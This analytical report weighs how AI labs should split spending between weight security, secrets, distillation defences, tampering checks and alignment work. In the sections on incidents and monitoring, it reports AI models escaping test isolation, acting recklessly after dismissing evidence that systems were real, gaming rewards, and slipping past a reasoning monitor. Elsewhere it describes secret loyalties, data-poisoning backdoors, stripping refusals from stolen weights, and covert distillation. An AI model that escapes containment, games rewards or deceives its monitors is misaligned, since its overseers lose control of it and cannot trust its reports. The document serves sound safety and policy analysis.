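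### Weights first, or secrets first?

Weights are the easier target to defend because, as Brundage argues, they are bulky and few people need the file. They are also useful to more thieves, since anyone with suitable hardware can run a stolen model at once. Labs have long prioritized protecting weights. In an older VentureBeat interview, *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's security chief, said he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting "that one file".

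The opposing argument is that a rival with the lab's methods and enough chips can train its own model, and then the next one. *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay in former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's series *Situational Awareness*, argued that secrets needed strong protection years before weights did. Stealing GPT-4 would have gained China little, it said, because better models would soon replace it, but labs were already inventing the methods behind those models. Aschenbrenner thought American labs' secrets could become worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power.

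That estimate depends on how far behind the thief is. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a tenfold advantage represents about two years of progress and a hundredfold advantage about four. A rival only six months behind would cut its computing needs by a factor of about 1.7, so if it spent $5 billion a year on computing, it could get the same results for about $2.9 billion. The advantage ends when the rival discovers the method for itself.

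Research secrets are also easier to defend than they seem. Aschenbrenner estimated that only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough. He also pointed out that trading firms keep secrets an employee could pass on in an hour's conversation.

Most labs should still apply the expensive controls to the weights first, because those controls protect weights more reliably than they protect secrets. Labs shouldn't delay the cheap measures for secrets, though, and they can build a strict compartment for the few ideas that would help a rival most. RAND considers it reasonable for a lab to protect its weights at level 4 and its secrets at level 2 if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

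### Distillation

A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without stealing anything from the lab's servers, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and developers often do it with their own models. Weight security doesn't stop a rival from doing it covertly, because the rival gets the answers through the same channel as paying customers.

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic attributed covert campaigns to seven Chinese labs. It counted these exchanges with Claude:

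| Lab | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic gives no count for SenseTime, which bought transcripts from data vendors, or for MiniMax, which ran a resale service through a shell company. Anthropic describes the methods in detail, but it competes with all seven labs, and outsiders can't check its attributions.

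Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 900 a day, which a busy customer's software might also send. The operators made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, and Alibaba used the results to train its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

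A distilled model imitates the original, so it can be less capable. Brundage noted in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 performed worse than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks, even if it had learned partly from one of them. The rival also needs a capable model of its own to start from, and it can distil only models it can query. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public.

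The copy also lacks the original's safeguards. Anthropic found in experiments that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected answers contain little about either subject. Distillation can therefore do some of the same harm to public safety as theft.

Defences against extraction belong to a different budget from guards and egress limits. Anthropic uses software to recognise extraction attempts, traces networks of fake accounts, and requires some suspicious customers to prove their identity. Claude also summarises its reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. Zhipu gave up on extracting cyber skills from Anthropic's Fable model after the safeguards degraded its results, but it then turned to another American lab's leading model and to the older Claude Opus 4.6. If a lab protects only its newest model, attackers can switch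 to its other models.

### What tampering adds to the bill

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides tampering into sabotage, which makes a model less capable and is usually revealed by ordinary performance tests, and subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker. For example, a subverted coding model might insert security flaws only when it recognises an American government project. A more capable model might have a "secret loyalty" and pursue the attacker's interests without any trigger.

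Attackers can tamper with a model without breaking into the lab, by planting malicious documents in its training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 such documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. If the number stays the same for larger models, an attacker facing a filter that catches 99.9% of these documents would only need to plant 250,000 of them. That is about 0.0003% of the text in a training set of 100 trillion tokens, so a lab can't solve the problem by buying a slightly better filter.

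Some integrity checks are cheap. A lab can confirm that the model it is running is the one it approved by comparing their hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file. It can also store training data where nobody can overwrite it, and plant known bad samples to test whether its filters still work. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that attackers can tamper with the code that runs a model as well as with its weights, so the lab has to check both.

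Checking a model for tampering during training is much harder, because its weights change at every step and there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them against. Saving a one-terabyte model at each of 100,000 steps would take 100 petabytes of storage, and each saved version would be another copy that could be stolen. A lab worried about both theft and tampering might keep fingerprints of most versions and store only a few in full.

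To guard against tampering, a lab also has to watch more people. It can prevent theft by concentrating on the few who can copy the weights, but tampering could also come from those who choose training data, write the filters or supply human feedback. Contractors who rate a model's answers, like those on Anthropic's feedback platforms, help shape the model without handling its weights. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that labs require several people to approve changes to data and models, keep logs that resist alteration, and strengthen their insider programmes.

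Those controls have to cover senior managers, who can often override security rules and have the most to gain from a model that is secretly loyal to them. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* calls for access rules that treat nobody as trusted by default, including executives. Banerjee and Aarne also warn that compartmentalizing knowledge of the data filters concentrates power in the few people who understand them.

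Nobody knows how often tampering happens. Banerjee points out that the most successful sabotage is the kind nobody hears about, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence of how common tampering is. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models and hide them from tests based only on a model's answers. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and think criminals have little to gain. They warn that many integrity measures slow work down significantly. A lab can reasonably start with fingerprints and joint approval, and pay for research into the harder checks.

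### A test for dividing the money

The useful question is how much closing one route would lower the lab's total loss while the other routes stay open. Suppose a lab faces these invented yearly risks:

- a 20% chance that a rival steals its weights, costing $10 billion
- a 50% chance that a rival learns its methods, costing $6 billion
- an 80% chance that a rival distils its model, costing $4 billion
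- a 5% chance of serious tampering, costing $10 billion

Theft, leaked methods and distillation all give a rival much the same advantage, so the lab counts only the largest of those losses if several happen in one year. Their combined expected cost, in billions of dollars, is

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 6 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 4 = 5.68

Tampering is a separate harm and adds $0.5 billion. Each package in the table costs $100 million a year.

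| Package | Change in yearly risk | Saving if this were the only route | Saving with the others open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | 20% to 10% | $1,000 million | $540 million |
| Distillation defences | 80% to 60% | $800 million | $320 million |
| Integrity checks | 5% to 2.5% | $250 million | $250 million |
| Protection of secrets | 50% to 40% | $600 million | $224 million |

Valuing each attack route separately nearly doubles the apparent value of weight security and ranks protecting secrets above integrity checks, when it should rank slightly below them. The order can change after each purchase. Once the lab has bought the weight and distillation packages, protecting secrets saves $324 million, because a rival has fewer other ways to get the same advantage.

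The best split also depends on the model and the thief. If the lab never releases the model, nobody outside can distil it, and the weight package saves $700 million. If distilled copies become so good that each costs the lab $8 billion, the weight package saves only $300 million and the distillation package saves $800 million. Against a gang that can't train models, almost all the money should go to protecting the weights.

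Staff controls reduce several risks at once, so a lab will undervalue them if it counts only the benefit to one budget. Suppose a $100 million insider-threat programme cuts the risk of weight theft from 20% to 19%, of leaked methods from 50% to 48% and of tampering from 5% to 4.5%. No single change reduces expected losses by more than $54 million, but together they reduce them by about $150 million, which is more than the programme costs.

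Attackers may also switch routes, as Zhipu switched models and as Anthropic expects thieves to do. If the distillation package raised the chance of weight theft by a quarter, from 20% to 25%, it would save only $30 million, less than it costs. If the lab had already halved the risk of weight theft, the same proportional rise would be from 10% to 12.5%, and the package would still save $215 million.

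## Weight security and other safety work

Weight security also competes with safety work outside the security budget, such as research on making models behave as their developers intend (alignment), tests for dangerous abilities, and safeguards that stop customers from misusing a model. A lab that neglects either may end up guarding a model that behaves badly or losing a well-behaved one to a thief within a month.

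### What the two kinds of work share

Money is probably the easiest resource to find. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and OpenAI at $852 billion in March, according to attacksurfaceai. A $100 million package of controls is less than 0.03% of Anthropic's valuation. Although a valuation isn't cash, a lab of that size could probably raise enough to fund both weight security and other safety work. A small lab may not be able to.

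Computing power is scarcer, because confidential computing and monitoring both use chips that could otherwise run alignment experiments. After several of its models got into outside systems in 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. But chips are easy to divide between uses, and a lab can also take them from product work or from training its next model.

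Engineers are harder to replace, because people who can secure a computing cluster can also build monitoring systems and safe test environments. In April 2026 Anthropic's security team led a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers rotated out of model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped building most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

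At the $500,000 a year assumed earlier for each employee, three months of those engineers' time would cost about $19 million. The people Anthropic describes came from products and model training, so security and safeguards could grow together. A lab has to choose between weight security and alignment research only if it has already decided how many people to keep on other work.

Access rules use up researchers' time. A product engineer can usually work through an interface, but some alignment research involves examining or changing the weights themselves. If a rule takes half a day a week from each of 100 alignment researchers, the lab loses the equivalent of ten researchers.

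Managers' tolerance for delay is probably the scarcest resource, and Anthropic used a lot of it in 2026. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month, and in the summer it paused the riskier ones for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some model work over safety concerns. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed.

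All these pauses dealt with how models behave or how well a lab contains them. Moving research onto an isolated network would take still more time. If a month is worth $500 million, as in the example at the start, managers who have already accepted two pauses may refuse a third, whatever its purpose.

### The case for security first

People who would put security first argue that theft of a lab's model weights ends its lead, that a lab without a lead can't be cautious without falling behind, and that safeguards on the original model don't apply to a stolen copy. If they are right, much of a lab's other safety work loses its value once the weights are stolen.

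A lab that is six months ahead might plan to spend two of those months on extra testing. If a rival steals the model, the lab's lead disappears at once, and the rival can move ahead while the lab is still testing. However, the thief gets only the current model. The lab keeps its staff, its chips and its plans for the next model, and a thief without enough chips can't make full use of the copy. A single theft therefore shortens most leads but doesn't permanently end them.

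The exception is a model that can do AI research, because a thief could use it to build better models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI development and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of any of the company's AI research teams. Google expects the speed-up at the first stage to come from many models built into a lab's working methods, so the weights alone would be worth less to a thief. Google considers this a reason against very costly security at that stage.

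Anthropic gives some support to the claim that caution requires a lead. According to GovAI, Anthropic argues against slowing down on its own partly because, if it fell behind, it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". But security that slows a lab uses up the lead it is meant to protect, so the argument supports quick and cheap controls much better than slow ones.

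The 2026 pauses also show that labs with close rivals can still exercise some caution. But the pauses lasted only days or weeks, so they provide little evidence about whether a lab would accept a delay of six months. A lead doesn't guarantee caution either, since managers can use the extra time to work on products instead.

The point about stolen copies is the hardest to answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people with the weights can often easily reverse training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. One Chinese model occasionally refused AISI's test tasks, and the testers got past this by trying again a few times. A thief with stolen weights could use either method.

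A stolen model keeps its trained behavior until someone changes it. A thief has an obvious reason to remove refusals, but may want to keep the model's honesty, or its reluctance to damage systems it was not asked to touch, because an unreliable agent is dangerous to its new owner too. Alignment research could therefore remain partly useful after a theft, unlike filters and account bans.

### How quickly others catch up

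The argument against prioritizing weight security over other safety work is that other developers soon match a leading model without stealing it. Some publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. If such a model will have the same abilities in three months, preventing a theft mostly delays attackers' access to those abilities by three months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open-weight model lags by finding the first day a publicly available proprietary model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

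Other measures give similar or somewhat longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. For cyberattack skills, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models.

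| Ability | Gap in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General, best open-weight model | 93 days | Raschka |
| General, best American open-weight model | 177 days | Raschka |
| General, average since January | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cyberattacks, models released by June | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyberattacks, October | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the cyber gap narrowed on AISI's tests. Barry's later, slightly longer figure comes from a different index, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

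Attackers can already do harm with freely available models, without stealing weights from a lab. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per exploit.

But all these figures compare publicly available models. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a lab's unreleased model is six months ahead of its public one, and open-weight models are three months behind the public one, stealing the unreleased model would put the thief nine months ahead of open-weight models. AISI also cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight developers will match the unusually large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

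Even a few months' delay before everyone has the same tools can be worthwhile, because it gives defenders time to fix their systems. The evidence therefore weakens the case for expensive protection much more for a model that customers already use than for one that the lab has kept to itself.

### A secure model can still do harm

In 2026, models under test at Anthropic and OpenAI got into outside systems with no thief involved. Anthropic has since found a fourth case with the same cause as its first three, a misconfigured exercise built by the same outside company. In all four cases, the instructions told the model it had no internet access.

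Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures. In its fuller assessment in September, it also blamed the models, which had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had carried on recklessly with their task. In a simulated version of one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

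Perfect protection of the weights file would not have made these models more careful. But Anthropic believes that isolating the test environments as intended would have prevented the incidents, and isolation is a security control. The OpenAI case is less reassuring because the models broke through their isolation. They were loose for several days before the company noticed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. The center expects robust containment to take years to develop.

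A lab can't rely on isolation or alignment alone. Better isolation would have prevented the four Anthropic incidents with less work than solving alignment, but once a model can find a flaw in the isolation, better alignment matters most.

### Who pays for strict access rules

Restrictions can also slow the people who look for such problems. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the July incidents, and resumed them only after asking testers to adopt new practices. Testers must now check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation. They should also first let the model try to escape under close supervision. These steps take time, but the delay is easy to justify because a misconfigured test can do real damage.

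Outside reviewers can need far more access than a strict security plan would normally allow. For its investigation of the incidents, METR has wide-ranging access to Anthropic's transcripts for an initial eight weeks, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with METR staff. Dividing information as strictly as RAND recommends for its highest security levels would make such a review much harder unless the lab planned for exceptions.

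Safety research also creates some of the models that most need protection. attacksurfaceai lists models without safeguards, which researchers use to measure dangerous abilities, and models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Anthropic made one of the latter by training on 80 environments that rewarded cheating or were vulnerable to it. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its environment and attack other systems. A thief who stole such a model would not need to remove its safeguards.

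attacksurfaceai would give risky internal models stronger security than the lab's public ones, and would ask staff how new rules affect their work before introducing them. This limits the slowdown to fewer projects, but alignment researchers would bear more than their share of it. A lab can compensate by giving them priority when it builds interfaces and secure workspaces.

Alignment research has another advantage over security, because it can make models at other labs safer too. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, argues that we are only as safe as the least safe model. He wants researchers to develop safety techniques effective enough to give developers a competitive advantage, so that every developer has a reason to adopt them. A guard protects only one lab, but shared designs for secure systems can spread as research does, so this argument counts mainly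 against spending on one lab's buildings and staff.

### Controls that do both jobs

Many controls work against thieves and misbehaving models alike.

| Control | Effect on a thief | Effect on a misbehaving model | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Removes routes for taking the weights out | Removes routes to outside systems | A capable model or thief may find a flaw |
| Logging and monitoring | Reveals unusual access | Reveals harmful actions | Reviewers can misread what they see |
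| Narrow permissions | A stolen account reaches less | An AI agent reaches less | Staff have to wait for access |
| Checking which weights produced an output | Can reveal data hidden in responses | Can reveal that someone has altered or swapped the model | Still at the prototype stage |

Google notes that weight security also protects against a model copying itself out of the company's systems, although RAND did not design its security levels for that case. During its spring effort, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to the weights. Both changes limit what an intruder or a runaway agent can do.

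Anthropic also built a prototype that checks whether responses came from a particular set of weights. To make it work, the company began cryptographically signing all its internal model traffic, which has already exposed one rare but harmless fault. Its planned logs of AI development would also serve both weight security and other safety work.

Limiting outbound bandwidth helps protect weights because they are large, but it does little to stop a misbehaving model from sending out a small harmful program. At the 13 kilobits per second in the earlier egress example, a 10-kilobyte program would get out in about six seconds. Against a misbehaving model, the lab has to restrict where traffic can go as well as how much can leave.

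Monitoring has a similar gap. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the past incidents, those that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another group of monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A lab that buys monitoring to detect thieves should test it separately on its own models before counting it as protection against both.

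### Spending until the returns are equal

A lab gets the most from a fixed budget when the last dollar spent on each programme prevents the same amount of harm. If the last dollar on weight security prevents $3 of expected harm and the last dollar on alignment prevents $5, the lab should move money to alignment until the two returns are equal. Economists call this the equal-marginal-returns rule.

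A hypothetical lab has $200 million to divide between weight security and other safety work, in portions of $50 million. It faces a 20% chance each year that its model will be stolen, and each portion spent on weight security halves the remaining chance. A stolen model would do $1 billion of harm for each month until an equally capable model is freely available, which the lab expects to take six months. A theft would therefore do $6 billion of harm. The returns on other safety work are simply assumed.

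| Portion | Harm prevented by weight security | Harm prevented by other safety work |
|---|---|---|
| First $50 million | $600 million | $450 million |
| Second $50 million | $300 million | $250 million |
| Third $50 million | $150 million | $160 million |
| Fourth $50 million | $75 million | $80 million |

The lab should buy two portions each of weight security and other safety work, which would prevent $1.6 billion of harm. Spending everything on weight security would prevent $1.125 billion, compared with $940 million if everything went to other safety work. The next portion would bring almost the same return in either programme.

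The best split changes with the lab's assumptions about theft:

| Assumption | Chance of theft | Harm per month | Lead | Weight security | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20% | $1 billion | 6 months | $100 million | $100 million |
| Open-weight models follow faster | 20% | $1 billion | 3 months | $50 million | $150 million |
| Private model far ahead | 20% | $1 billion | 12 months | $150 million | $50 million |
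| Theft very unlikely | 2% | $1 billion | 6 months | $0 | $200 million |
| Much more dangerous model | 20% | $10 billion | 6 months | $200 million | $0 |

The budget split here depends only on the product of the chance of theft, the monthly harm and the lead, so halving the lead has the same effect as halving the chance of theft. Weight security gets nothing if the product is below $160 million and the whole budget if it is above $7.2 billion. The upper limit is 45 times the lower one, and two sensible people could easily disagree about the harm by that much.

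The "nothing" in the table refers to extra spending by a lab that already has basic controls. The example also assumes the harm stops once an equally capable model is freely available. If a state used the stolen model to start building better ones, the harm could last much longer, and the lab should spend more on security.

Weight security and other safety work also affect each other. Suppose a filter on the lab's servers would prevent $100 million of harm, but a thief could undo all the benefit by stealing the model. With a 20% chance of theft, the filter is worth $80 million. If better security cuts the chance to 10%, the filter is worth $90 million, and the lab should count the extra $10 million as a benefit of security.

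If a lab's scarce resource is something other than money, it should compare how much harm each option prevents per unit of that resource. Suppose the first portion of weight security delays the next model by four weeks, and the first portion of other work delays it by two. Weight security then prevents $150 million of harm per week of delay, and the other work prevents $225 million. A lab whose managers will accept only a short delay should therefore start with the other work, although weight security prevents more harm per dollar.

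### What labs and funders reveal

No lab appears to have published how it divides money or staff between weight security and alignment research, but their other decisions give some clues. Anthropic used to routinely check a sample of its training data against the document that sets out how Claude should behave. It stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and a later rerun again found nothing. This decision is close to applying the equal-returns rule to work outside security.

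Anthropic has run workloads in its prototype isolated environments to measure how much productivity is lost, but it has not published the results. They would help other labs more than another general warning that security slows work, because the lost time is what outsiders know least about in the tradeoff between security and productivity.

Google is more open about its trade-off, but it weighs security against innovation rather than other safety work. Google DeepMind (2024) warned that stronger protection could slow innovation and reduce access to AI. Google DeepMind (2025) added that one developer's security is worth much less to society if others do not follow. Google's 2026 framework allows weaker security than it recommends if the protection at least matches what other developers give similar models. The framework gives no rule for choosing between hiring a security engineer and hiring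 an alignment researcher.

Funders have said little about how to divide spending between weight security and other safety work. Foresight Institute's *Security Level 5 Task Force* (2026) describes the project as a way to keep unsafe models from spreading and to "buy time to develop technical alignment solutions". The extra time helps only if a lab also pays people to work on alignment, and the page doesn't recommend how much to spend on security and how much on alignment research.

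Expert opinion offers a partial substitute. In *Expert Survey* (2025), 53 experts rated 105 areas of technical AI safety and security research by importance and by how much progress seemed possible. They found early warning and monitoring of AI risks especially promising, including tests for specific dangerous abilities and better oversight of AI agents. The ratings can help a lab choose research topics, but they don't measure the return on its next dollar, which also depends on the cost of the work and how much the lab already spends on it.
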